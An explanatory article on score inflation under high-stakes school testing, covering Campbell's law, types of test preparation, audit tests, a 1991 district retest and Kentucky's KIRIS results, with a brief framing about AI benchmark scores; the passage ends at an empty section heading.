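# Score inflation under high-stakes testing in schools, and what it tells us about AI benchmarks

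## What score inflation is and why it happens

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in learning. For example, a school's mathematics scores may rise for years while its pupils' knowledge of mathematics improves more slowly or not at all. It occurs mainly on high-stakes tests, whose results bring rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools. Researchers have measured it since 1990, mostly in the United States, by giving pupils a second test that nobody had prepared them for.

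American schools used standardised tests long before much depended on the results. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that publishers sold them largely as diagnostic tools in the first decades after the Second World War. (Daniel Koretz, who teaches educational measurement at Harvard, has done much of the research on score inflation.) By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states had minimum competency tests, which typically decided whether a pupil could graduate from high school, according to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025). In the 1990s, states such as Kentucky began to reward and penalise whole schools for changes in their scores. The No Child Left Behind Act, in force from 2002, made a version of that system a condition of the largest share of federal aid under the act, and many states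 later extended the consequences to individual teachers. Policies that judge schools or teachers by their pupils' scores are called test-based accountability.

AI developers face a related pressure. They compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high score helps them attract customers and investors. A benchmark score can also rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, and the school research offers tested ways to check whether it has.

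### A small sample of a large domain

A year of third-grade mathematics covers far more than a one-hour test can. Test designers therefore choose a few dozen questions from the domain, meaning all the knowledge and skill that the score should represent, and people who use the score infer how well students know the rest.

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) explains the inference with a hypothetical example. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies and writes a test of 40 words. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), cites Koretz's estimate that a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words. The test therefore covers less than half of one per cent of the domain. It can still work if the publisher chooses words that some applicants know and others do not. "Carpet" is useless because everyone knows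 it, and "siliculose" because nobody does, but "feckless" is useful because only some applicants know it. If the publisher replaces "feckless" with the equally difficult "parsimonious", a few applicants gain a mark and a few lose one, but the average over a large group stays the same. Specialists call this kind of variation in individual scores measurement error.

Suppose someone gets hold of the list, stops each applicant on the way in and teaches all 40 words. An applicant who already knew 20 of them goes from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, but their vocabulary has grown by only 20 words in 11,000, or about 0.2 per cent. Applicants who listened carefully outscore better-read applicants who did not. Koretz stresses that nothing was wrong with the 40 words. They stopped working as a sample because, after the lesson, knowing them no longer went along with knowing the other 10,960. Averaging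 over many applicants reduces measurement error, but it does not help here because the lesson pushed everybody's score in the same direction.

In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions as long as nobody treats those thousand differently from the rest. If a campaign learned their names and canvassed only them, the poll would show a surge in support that would not appear in the election results.

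Teachers rarely see the next test in advance, so inflation in real schools depends on predictability. The test has to resemble previous ones closely enough for teachers to use old papers as a guide. Koretz gives several reasons why it usually does. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, and parents and teachers object to surprises. Similar questions also reduce statistical noise when officials compare one year with the next, so measurement specialists have often considered similarity desirable. Under high stakes, however, it makes the estimates more biased as well as more precise. One proposed remedy, the self-monitoring assessment, includes unfamiliar check questions in the high-stakes test.

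### Campbell's law

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, who presented an early version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. In the published paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), he argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on that indicator become, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Under this principle, known as Campbell's law, the indicator becomes a worse guide to the activity and the activity itself gets worse, though either can happen without the other.

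Campbell's examples came from many fields. Some American police departments, under pressure to raise their clearance rate (the share of crimes solved), put off recording complaints until they had solved them. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number.

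The school example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, and that they had done so.

Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". But he argued that once scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", and the teaching suffers as well. Campbell also admitted that the evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal. The law gives only the direction of the effect, so the size of the distortion in a given school system, and whether real learning accompanies it, have to be measured.

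Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording came later, but the law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. Economists have since built a formal model of this problem, in which workers whose pay depends on one measurable task put less effort into their other tasks.

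Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a leading developer of American achievement tests, that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction", to the neglect of what the test was supposed to stand for. At the time, scores had few formal consequences. Koretz (2016) argues in *Measuring Postsecondary Competencies* that modest pressure is enough to inflate scores. The first study to measure inflation, built around a retest in 1990, took place in a district whose teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the formal sanctions that came later.

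### Ways of preparing pupils for a test

The term "teaching to the test" covers too many different things to be very useful. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) replaced it with seven types of test preparation, classified by their likely effect on the meaning of scores: teaching more, working harder, working more effectively, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

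Supporters of test-based accountability hope it will lead to more teaching time, harder work and better methods. All three can raise students' mastery of the domain, and those gains should show up on other tests and outside school. Koretz cautions that a school that abolishes recess or piles on homework may gain little and may leave children disliking the subject. At the other extreme, cheating, such as correcting answer sheets or giving students the test questions in advance, raises scores with almost no improvement in mastery.

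Reallocation means moving teaching time, homework or good teachers from material the test leaves out to material it covers. Some of it is desirable. If a ninth-grade test shows that pupils cannot solve simple equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. The gain is real if that time comes from trivial material, but the score overstates what pupils know if the time comes from material that matters to the domain and carries little weight on the test. Studies going back decades confirm that many teachers reallocate in response to tests, and some studies have found that principals move their most effective teachers into the tested grades.

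Many public complaints are about reallocation between subjects, such as cutting history to make room for mathematics. This may be bad for pupils, but, as Koretz points out, it does not bias the mathematics score as a measure of mathematics. Only reallocation within a subject does that. But if officials treat the mathematics score as a measure of the whole school, cutting history does bias it, because the score is then meant to reflect history too.

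Coaching is preparation aimed at incidental features of a test, such as its question formats, its scoring rules or small details of content that recur from year to year. A little coaching can make scores more accurate. For example, young children who have never used a machine-read answer sheet will score below their real level until somebody shows them how to fill it in. But most coaching wastes time or inflates scores. Koretz gives the example of a commercial guide to a Massachusetts mathematics test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem often used right triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5, so that pupils wouldn't have to work out a difficult square root. The guide suggested memorising the common ratios, which would let a pupil answer such a question without knowing the theorem.

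Reallocation and coaching therefore make scores misleading in different ways. When a teacher reallocates time to the tested topics, pupils do learn those topics, and the error is to assume they know the rest of the subject equally well. A pupil coached to memorise 3:4:5 may not know even the tested topic. Koretz describes research on coaching as more rudimentary than research on reallocation, since few studies have looked closely at the incidental details of particular tests. Many studies have, however, found teachers imitating the test's formats in ordinary lessons.

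The remaining type, alignment, means matching teaching and tests to an official curriculum. Its supporters often say it protects against inflation, and that claim is easier to judge after the arithmetic has been explained.

### The arithmetic of inflation

Koretz and colleagues treat both the domain and the test as weighted sums of the same elements of performance. An element's weight in the domain is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Its weight on the test is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Because tests are short, many test weights are zero.

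In simplified form, let topic *i* have weight *w* in the domain and weight *t* on the test, with each set of weights adding up to one, and let mastery of the topic change by *d*. Then:

real gain = Σ *wᵢdᵢ*

score gain = Σ *tᵢdᵢ*

inflation = score gain − real gain = Σ (*tᵢ* − *wᵢ*)*dᵢ*

Suppose a test covers three of the five equally important topics in a domain, and teachers shift time to those three. Mastery of each tested topic rises by 12 points, and mastery of each untested topic falls by 6.

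| Topic | Weight in domain (*w*) | Weight on test (*t*) | Change in mastery (*d*) | *w* × *d* | *t* × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/5 | 1/3 | +12 | +2.4 | +4 |
| B | 1/5 | 1/3 | +12 | +2.4 | +4 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/3 | +12 | +2.4 | +4 |
| D | 1/5 | 0 | −6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| E | 1/5 | 0 | −6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | +4.8 | +12 |

The score rises by 12 points and mastery of the domain by 4.8, so the other 7.2 points are inflation. Pupils did learn something, and a gain can be partly real and partly inflated.

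Scores can be inflated even when no topic gets worse. If topics D and E had stayed the same, the domain would have risen by 7.2 and inflation would have been 4.8. If they had risen by 12 like the others, there would have been no inflation. If they had fallen by 18, the domain would not have changed. The score rises by 12 in all three of these cases and in the original example, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which one happened.

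Coaching fits the same scheme if the list of elements includes features such as question format, which have weight on the test but none in the domain. Suppose pupils also learn an answering trick worth 3 points on every tested topic. The score then rises by 15, the gain in the domain is still 4.8, and inflation grows to 10.2.

Whether scores count as inflated depends on the domain weights, and people can disagree about those. Anyone who cares only about topics A, B and C can set *w* equal to *t*, and the inflation disappears by definition. The Texarkana contractors' defence amounted to this argument. A claim that scores are inflated therefore always refers to some domain, and Koretz concedes that the people who use scores seldom specify the domain as closely as they should.

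### Why alignment is not a safeguard

People often respond to worries about score inflation by arguing that a good test is worth teaching to. If the state writes a sound curriculum and the test follows it, they say, teachers who focus on the test are teaching what the state wants. Eduwonkette quotes Koretz's account of a principal who made this argument to a Harvard audience. The principal, who ran a high-scoring school with mostly poor and minority pupils, said the state's test measured important knowledge, so teaching to it meant pupils learned important things.

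Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that there are many good reasons to align tests with a curriculum, but that alignment does not protect against inflation. In *Measuring Up*, he calls alignment "just reallocation by another name". In the worked example, all five topics could come straight from the official curriculum and every question could match it perfectly, but the test would still cover only three of the five topics, and inflation would still be 7.2. Inflation depends on the importance of the material that loses teaching time, and a test with no irrelevant questions can still leave out a great deal that is relevant.

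Alignment can even make score inflation worse. In the interview with Eduwonkette, Koretz describes how schools narrow official standards to lists of "power standards" or "eligible standards". In practice, these lists describe how a skill tends to appear on one state's test, and pupils then practise the skill in that form. Koretz borrows a phrase from the measurement specialist Audrey Qualls, who argues that real gains require pupils to cope with "unfamiliar particulars", because employers and university teachers will not rewrite their problems to look like the state test.

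Different standards may partly explain why state scores rise faster than scores on a national test. The commentator Kevin Carey raised this objection, and Eduwonkette set out to answer it. States wrote their own curricula, and a pupil who learns what Ohio requires may not learn what a national panel requires. But a state test samples only part of the state's own standards, so a mismatch with the national ones cannot fully explain the gap. Koretz also doubts that state standards cover everything people want from schools. An employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, for example, might hire school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. When each had its own standards, the employer would hardly have expected different mathematics from each group.

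Koretz's 2005 recommendations therefore went beyond alignment. They included redesigning tests to make scores harder to inflate, setting targets that schools can reach legitimately, using several measures, and giving professional judgement a role again.

### Checking a gain with a second test

Researchers cannot observe every *d* in the formula, but they can draw a second sample from the domain. Koretz reasons that if a rise on the high-stakes test reflects mastery of the domain, a similar rise should appear on another test that supports similar conclusions. This second test, called an audit test, has few or no consequences, and no one prepares for it. Researchers estimate inflation as the gap between the two gains.

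The comparison is reliable only to the extent that both tests cover the same domain, similar pupils take them and try similarly hard, and nobody has prepared the pupils specially for the audit test.

The condition about the domain is hard to check because an audit test is itself a sample. In the five-topic example, an audit test of three topics could by chance pick A, B and C and show a gain of 12, which would hide all the inflation. With two drilled topics and one neglected one, it would show a gain of 6, and with one drilled topic and both neglected ones, no gain. The average over all ten possible choices of three topics is 4.8, the true gain, but a single audit can be far off. Real tests of the same subject also diverge when nobody is under pressure. Koretz reports that during the 1970s, the scores of groups of Iowa pupils fell nearly twice as fast on one low-stakes test in eighth grade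 as the same groups' scores did on another test a year later. A narrow gap between tests is therefore weak evidence either way, but Koretz regards differences as large as Iowa's as infrequent and concludes that a sufficiently wide gap between tests of similar purpose makes inflation likely.

To keep the pupils comparable, researchers give both tests to the same children or to random samples from the same population. Schools can undermine this comparison by manipulating which pupils sit the test, which Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists among the documented responses to accountability. If weak pupils stay at home for the state test but take the audit test, the two results differ for reasons unrelated to teaching.

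Critics of audit tests often point out that children have no reason to try on a test that does not count. Low effort reduces audit scores, but it does not distort the trend if it stays constant. Pupils who give 90 per cent of their best every year will still show a gain if they have learned more. But if pupils grow more bored with the audit test over the years, the audit gain will be too small and the estimate of inflation too large.

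But if teachers break the ban on special preparation and drill students for the audit test too, the gains on both tests are partly inflated, and the gap between them understates the inflation. The same happens when the two tests share a question format, because a trick for eliminating wrong answers works equally well on both.

American studies most often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, as the audit test. Schools first gave it in 1969–70. It is given to samples of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools, so teachers gain nothing by preparing classes for it. Results are reported for the nation and the states, so researchers can compare a state's gain on its own test with its gain on NAEP. The early results were lists of the percentage of correct answers to individual questions, which Ho and Polikoff note made progress over time hard to follow.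 Scores on a common scale came later. They also call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because state and national leaders answer publicly for the results. Its reliability as a measure of progress is also open to question. Koretz observed in 2015 that over the previous two decades, fourth-grade mathematics scores had risen considerably faster on the main NAEP than on a separate long-term version of the same assessment.

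Different tests usually have different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out pupils' scores are, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the average score. When scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average, and a pupil in the exact middle who improves by half an SD overtakes roughly a fifth of the others. A gain of 12 points on a state test with an SD of 40 is 0.3 SD. If the same pupils gain 3 points on an audit test with an SD of 30, they have gained only 0.1 SD there, so two thirds of the state gain did not carry over.

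Newspapers and officials usually prefer another figure, the percentage of pupils above a cut score, the mark that counts as passing or proficient. This percentage is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on how many pupils start just below the mark. A five-point improvement lifts many more pupils past the mark in a group where many were already close to it, so two groups that learned the same amount can show very different progress. In the interview with Eduwonkette, Koretz cites work by Bob Linn, another measurement researcher, on whether the gap between groups of American pupils was closing. Linn got very different answers from the NAEP data depending on whether he used scale scores, the percentage above "Basic" or the percentage above "Proficient".

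## A school district retested with its old test, 1986 to 1990

### Every state above average

In the 1980s John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that the state's elementary schools kept reporting scores above the national average. West Virginia had the second-lowest income per head in the country and the third-lowest college entrance scores. Cannell wondered which states could be doing worse, so his citizens' group, Friends for Education, wrote to all 50 to ask. Cannell (1987), in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, reported that no state was below average at the elementary level. All 32 states that tested these pupils statewide scored above the national norm. In the other 18, where districts ran their own tests, the group telephoned the largest districts and found that most were above average in every state. Of the 3,503 districts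 with results, 82 per cent scored above the norm.

The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town in Garrison Keillor's radio show where "all the children are above average". Some high scores were unsurprising. In Iowa, 95.8 per cent of schools were above average in sixth grade, but the state also had the highest college admission scores in the nation (Education Week, 1987). A report from the Southern Regional Education Board, an association of southern states, later supported Cannell's findings, according to Education Week (1988).

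More than half of all pupils can be above average on such a test because it compares them with an earlier sample of pupils, called the norm group. The publisher tests this group when the test is new and reports everyone else's scores relative to it for the next eight to ten years. A child at the 65th percentile has done better than 65 per cent of the norm group. Publishers said the high scores showed that pupils had improved since the norm group sat the test.

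Cannell disagreed. He argued that the norms had been too low from the start. The publisher of the Metropolitan Achievement Test set its norms in 1984–85, and every state that used the new edition in 1985–86 was already above the 50th percentile, when the norms had hardly had time to age. He also argued that schools reused the same questions every year and worked them into their lessons, which would explain why scores kept rising. The three states that varied their questions or the schools they sampled reported no improvement in the latest year, while every state that used a commercial test with unchanged questions reported gains. When Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old test with a newer edition in 1986, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points.

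Scores did not drop significantly when West Virginia changed editions in 1984, and in Arkansas they went up after a switch. Cannell suspected that publishers had made the new editions easier, but the only evidence came from applying a readability formula to passages from two tests.

A second report by Friends for Education (1989) put more of the blame on cheating by school staff. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges* that 48 states were now above average. The exceptions, Louisiana and Arizona, had recently started using new tests.

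### Old norms or teaching to the test

*Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990) investigated the basis for Cannell's claim. Robert Linn later summarised the pattern in *Test-Based Accountability*. Scores rose substantially in the first few years after a state or district adopted a test, then almost always dropped sharply in the first year of its replacement. (Exam grades in England have also dropped and recovered after reforms.) Linn concluded that the gains were spurious and came from teachers' familiarity with a particular test. But *Assessments and Accountability* (Linn, 2001) still listed old norms among the possible reasons for rising scores, along with repeated use of the same test forms, the exclusion of some pupils, and teaching narrowed to the tested skills and question types.

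These explanations are hard to separate. If pupils had really improved since the norms were set, their scores should also have risen on NAEP, the national assessment that nobody prepares for. Linn, Graue and Sanders found that NAEP results did not support the gains of the late 1980s. The drop in scores after a change of test is more ambiguous. A new test usually has more recent norms, which are higher if pupils across the country have improved. Scores would then fall even in a district where nobody had taught to the old test.

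One way to settle this is to give pupils their district's old test some years after the district has replaced it. The questions and norms are the same as before, so neither can explain a change in the scores.

### One district, two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used its old test to retest a large, poor urban district with many black and Hispanic pupils. In the median school of their sample, three quarters of the third-graders received free lunches. They had to promise the district anonymity. Many other districts had refused to take part, and one that had agreed pulled out weeks before testing for fear of the political consequences of being identified.

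The district used ordinary commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. Until spring 1986 it gave a test that the researchers called Test C. In 1987 it switched to a competing test, Test B, whose norms were seven years newer than Test C's.

In 1990 the researchers randomly picked whole third-grade classes within schools and randomly divided the schools into groups. One group, with 840 pupils in 36 schools, took Test C, which the district had not used for four years. Other groups took a different version of Test B or a new test the researchers had written. All these pupils also took Test B as part of the district's normal programme.

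The district reported its results in grade equivalents, which express a score as a school year and month. A grade equivalent of 3.7 is the typical score of a pupil seven months into third grade, and a difference of 0.1 is one academic month. Since the district tested in spring, 3.7 was also the national median for third-graders at the time of testing.

| Year | Test | Median school, mathematics | Median school, reading |
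|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last year of use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987 | Test B, first year of use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | Test B, fourth year of use | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the median school's score fell by about half an academic year when the district switched to Test B. It then rose by six months, making up all the lost ground, with much of the recovery coming between the first and second years. By 1990 the published scores were back at their 1986 level, about half a year above the national median. But on Test C, the old test, the median school scored four months lower in 1990 than in 1986.

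The figure of 3.83 is still too high for a fair comparison with the Test B result, because the norms for Test C were seven years older and therefore easier. Koretz and colleagues used the publisher's conversion tables to restate the Test C scores against norms set within a year of those for Test B. This lowered the scores by another month or two, leaving the median school at 3.7 on Test C, six months below its 4.3 on Test B.

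That is the same figure as in 1987, when Test B was new. The two tests have different scales, so the match should not be taken too literally. But it suggests that the district's median school was close to the national average in third-grade mathematics when teachers had not prepared pupils for the test, and seemed half a year ahead when the test was familiar. If so, the 1986 score was probably inflated too, and the four-month fall on Test C need not mean that the pupils of 1990 knew less mathematics than those of 1986.

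The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored three years and three months lower. Only five schools did better on Test C, none by much more than three months. The highest school median was 8.4 on Test B and 5.1 on Test C. Koretz and colleagues pointed out that Test B's scale stretches out high scores, which accounts for some of this. But the top schools had also pulled further ahead each year, and the researchers thought test preparation might have contributed.

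A change in the district's population could also have lowered the scores on Test C. Scores tended to fall further in schools whose minority enrolment had grown, with a correlation of −0.31 in mathematics. But the typical school's minority enrolment had changed by less than two percentage points in four years, too little to explain a general decline. The fall on Test C had almost no relationship with a school's minority enrolment or its share of pupils on free lunches, although Koretz and colleagues had expected more inflation in schools with more minority pupils.

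The sampled classes that took Test C tended to do better on Test B than the rest of their schools, so the researchers lowered the Test C results to compensate. They made the correction in percentile ranks because a correction in grade equivalents could have exaggerated the gap in their favour.

### The same pupils on two tests

Comparisons between school medians need these corrections because the medians come from different children. Koretz and colleagues therefore also compared each pupil's scores on two tests, using roughly 750 pupils in 34 schools who took both the district's Test B and Test C in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, after the adjustment for norms.

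Test C may have covered somewhat different topics from Test B, so the researchers also wrote Alternate Test B. It matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum but asked about it in other ways. Some questions required a written answer, and some multiple-choice questions had more than one correct option.

Such questions are harder for most children, however they have been taught. To allow for this, the researchers gave both tests to pupils in two other districts that did not prepare for Test B, and used the results to work out which scores on one test corresponded to which scores on the other. One of those districts had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing with a different test. If the pupils in the study knew the material as well as their Test B scores implied, they should have received about the corresponding score on the alternate test. In mathematics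 they scored 15 percentile points lower.

| Second test | Subject | Difference from Test B, academic months | Difference from Test B, percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, newer norms | Mathematics | −7 | −16 |
| | Reading | 0 | −4 |
| | Vocabulary | −2 | −13 |
| Alternate Test B | Mathematics | −7 | −15 |
| | Reading | −3 | −7 |
| Parallel form of Test B | Mathematics | −1 | 0 |
| | Reading | −1 | −2 |
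| | Vocabulary | +1 | +2 |

The two large gaps in mathematics are more convincing together than alone, because neither an unfamiliar format nor a mismatch in topics can explain both. Test C had the same format as Test B but may have differed in content, while the alternate test had matching content in a different format. Different groups of pupils took Test C and the alternate test, and both groups scored seven months lower than on Test B.

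### Weaker evidence in reading

The reading results are mixed. The median school's score dropped by eight months when Test B replaced Test C, a larger drop than in mathematics, and its score on Test C was four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Both changes look like the result of inflated scores on the old test. But in 1990 the median school did very slightly better on Test C than on Test B once the norms were comparable, and the median pupil received the same grade equivalent on both.

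Part of the explanation is that the district's reading scores on Test B never recovered from the initial drop. The median school gained only one month between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain to inflate. Schools seem to have learned how to raise mathematics scores on Test B but not reading scores. Even so, pupils scored three months lower in reading on the alternate test, and the average of the school medians, which gives more weight to a few very high-scoring schools, was about three months lower on Test C. Koretz and colleagues had expected weaker evidence in reading because Linn, Graue and Sanders had found less inflation there in the national data.

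Whether vocabulary scores were inflated depends partly on the unit of measurement. The median pupil's score was only two months lower on Test C than on Test B, but that gap was 13 percentile points, almost as large as in mathematics.

### Whether the pupils tried

Nothing depended on the researchers' tests, either for the pupils or for their schools, so low effort could have produced the gap.

To check whether pupils tried less when a test did not count, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 of them a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same content, format and difficulty. The pupils took this uncounted test a few weeks after the district's own testing. Their scores were within one academic month and two percentile points of their official scores in all three subjects. If they had stopped trying, these scores should have fallen too.

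The parallel form was also a check on one kind of cheating. If teachers had given pupils the answers to Test B or corrected their answer sheets afterwards, official scores would have risen, but scores on the parallel form, which had different questions, would not. Teaching aimed at Test B's usual topics and formats would have raised both. The two sets of scores matched closely, which suggests that most of the inflation in mathematics came from ordinary lessons built around the test, assuming teachers had not seen the parallel form.

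The researchers acknowledged that taking Test B a few weeks earlier was good practice for the parallel form, and that the benefit could have hidden a loss of effort in this check. For this to explain the mathematics results, however, low effort would have had to lower pupils' scores by about seven months, and taking the test once before would have had to raise them by nearly as much. Another weakness of the check is that the group was small and scored higher than the sample as a whole.

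The researchers reported results only for third grade. In *The Testing Charade* (2017), Koretz wrote that the fifth-grade results were more extreme but potentially misleading, because the older children's motivation was in doubt.

### Phelps's criticisms

The study's most persistent critic is Richard Phelps, a researcher who has worked in test development. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argued that lax security causes score inflation and that high stakes do not. He objected that a conference paper with preliminary findings from a single district had become the main evidence for a widely held belief. Nobody outside the team knows which district or tests were involved, so nobody can repeat the study or compare the tests' content. Koretz later explained that the agreement with the district barred naming even the tests, because they might have identified the district.

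Phelps also asked why two tests from different publishers should be expected to give the same result. Curricula, textbooks and teachers all change in four years, and other researchers had found that competing fourth-grade mathematics tests covered noticeably different topics. This is a reasonable objection to the Test C results alone, but it does not explain the equally large gap on the alternate test, which the researchers had matched to Test B and to the district's curriculum at the time. The researchers did have to assume that pupils in the two comparison districts were a fair guide to how much harder the new question formats were, and children in a very poor district might struggle more with written answers for reasons unrelated to test preparation.

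Phelps went further in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (2017), a review of *The Testing Charade*, and denied that most modern state tests are samples. He argued that test developers write at least one question for every standard in the curriculum, so the test covers the whole domain. But one question is still a small sample of what a standard requires. Lorrie Shepard, who co-wrote the 1991 study, described a third-grade test in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that asked children to circle one third of three ice cream cones. The district's practice materials asked them to circle one third of three umbrellas. Shepard reported that many children who had practised only this version could not circle two thirds of nine popsicle sticks.

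Phelps also objected to the word "high-stakes". The 1991 paper described the district's testing only as "perceived as high-stakes", and Koretz later confirmed that low scores did not hold pupils back or put tenured teachers' jobs at risk, and that there were no cash rewards. Phelps concluded that the test had no stakes as people now use the term. This is partly a dispute about definitions, since researchers at the time counted the publication of scores in newspapers as high stakes. The objection still matters because the study had no comparison district without pressure. The researchers found that scores were inflated under public pressure, but they could not measure how much of the inflation the pressure had caused.

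Phelps found the parallel-form result suspicious for the same reason. In experiments, motivation usually has a large effect on scores, so if pupils did equally well when the test did not count, perhaps the official test did not count either. But the pressure in this district fell on teachers and principals, and it could change what they taught all year without changing how hard an eight-year-old tried on test day.

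Phelps drew on Cannell's second report for evidence about test security. In South Carolina, for example, teachers could look through the commercial test before testing day, while the state kept its graduation exam in sealed booklets. Cannell had found inflated scores on tests like the commercial one, almost none of which carried formal consequences. But he did not check the secure exams against a second test, so his report cannot show that their scores were sound.

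Phelps also reanalysed Cannell's figures by state. As a rough measure of inflation, he took each state's margin above the national norm and subtracted its advantage on NAEP. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. But when Phelps analysed several factors together in the 20 states with complete data, security had no detectable effect. States with high-stakes tests had somewhat less inflation, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A low NAEP score was the strongest predictor of inflation, partly because Phelps had used NAEP to calculate the inflation measure. Phelps acknowledged that the data were poor for testing Cannell's theory, since many states ran several tests and may have described the security of a test other than the one in Cannell's figures.

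In the 1991 study, the parallel form makes leaked answers and altered answer sheets unlikely explanations for the gap in mathematics. It does not rule out that teachers studied the test in advance and then taught its topics and question types. That could have contributed to the inflation the researchers measured, and tighter security might have reduced it. Koretz told Rothman (1991), in *Question & Answer*, that there was "only one possible explanation" for the results, which was teaching tailored closely to the district's tests. The scores support that explanation better than any other, but the evidence is indirect because they measure how pupils did on each test, not what happened in their classrooms.

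## Kentucky and Texas: state tests against the national assessment

In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues retested a district that used an ordinary commercial multiple-choice test, so their results left open whether a better test would produce inflated scores under the same pressure. Kentucky soon tried one. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, describe the state's programme as one of several attempts to replace multiple-choice tests with performance assessments, which ask pupils to write out an answer or carry out a task. Policymakers hoped these assessments would avoid the poor teaching and inflated scores that had often followed when schools were held accountable for multiple-choice results.

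A statewide programme was also easier to check than a single district's, because by 1992 NAEP, the national assessment, was reporting results for individual states. Researchers could use these results without promising anonymity or persuading a nervous district to take part.

### Kentucky's written test

Kentucky first gave the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, or KIRIS, in the 1991–92 school year. The test relied on open-ended questions that pupils answered in writing. It followed the state's academic standards, and its designers meant it to be worth teaching to. It placed pupils at one of four levels, from "novice" to "distinguished". In mathematics, "proficient" was about as hard to reach on KIRIS as on NAEP.

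Schools whose scores rose enough earned bonuses. If a school did badly, the state could declare it "in crisis", send in outside educators to manage it and let its pupils transfer. In 1994 the president of the Kentucky Education Association told Education Week that the state should delay both rewards and sanctions until somebody had proved the test valid and reliable.

Koretz and Barron found that very little of the rise in fourth-grade KIRIS reading scores reflected real improvement. Between 1992 and 1994, scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz later told Education Week that the two should have moved more or less together, and that the comparison showed the state gains to be "bogus".

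Two-year changes in a state's NAEP score are noisy because only a sample of pupils takes the test. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use data from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that less than half of the variation in these changes reflects real differences in progress, with the rest due to sampling error. Sampling error may therefore explain Kentucky's slight fall, but it could hardly have hidden an improvement as large as the one on KIRIS. In *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) warn that comparing a state test with NAEP is useful only when the two trends differ very widely, as they did in fourth-grade reading in Kentucky.

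*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which people in Kentucky's schools attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. The respondents had no obvious reason to play down their own success.

College entrance scores support the same conclusion. Kentucky's average on the ACT, an admissions exam, stayed flat through the 1990s, according to *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, a critical account published by the Hoover Institution. This is weaker evidence than NAEP because the pupils who take the ACT are mainly those considering college, and their share of the age group can change from year to year.

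Some of the rise on KIRIS may have come from greater effort. Twelfth-graders had little reason to care about the test, and their scores fell in its second year. In 1994 they gained substantially in four subjects, and an official attributed part of the improvement on the written questions to "a big change in motivation". Pupils who try harder can score higher without knowing more than the previous year's class.

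Koretz told Education Week that KIRIS produced some of the most serious examples of inflation in the research literature. Written questions rule out some tricks, such as eliminating wrong options, but they take longer to answer than multiple-choice ones, so an hour of testing covers fewer topics. Teachers who have seen past tests can still drill the kind of answer that earns marks. Brian Stecher and Sheila Barron also found that when Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and mathematics in fifth, teachers spent more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested.

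### A later gain that did appear on NAEP

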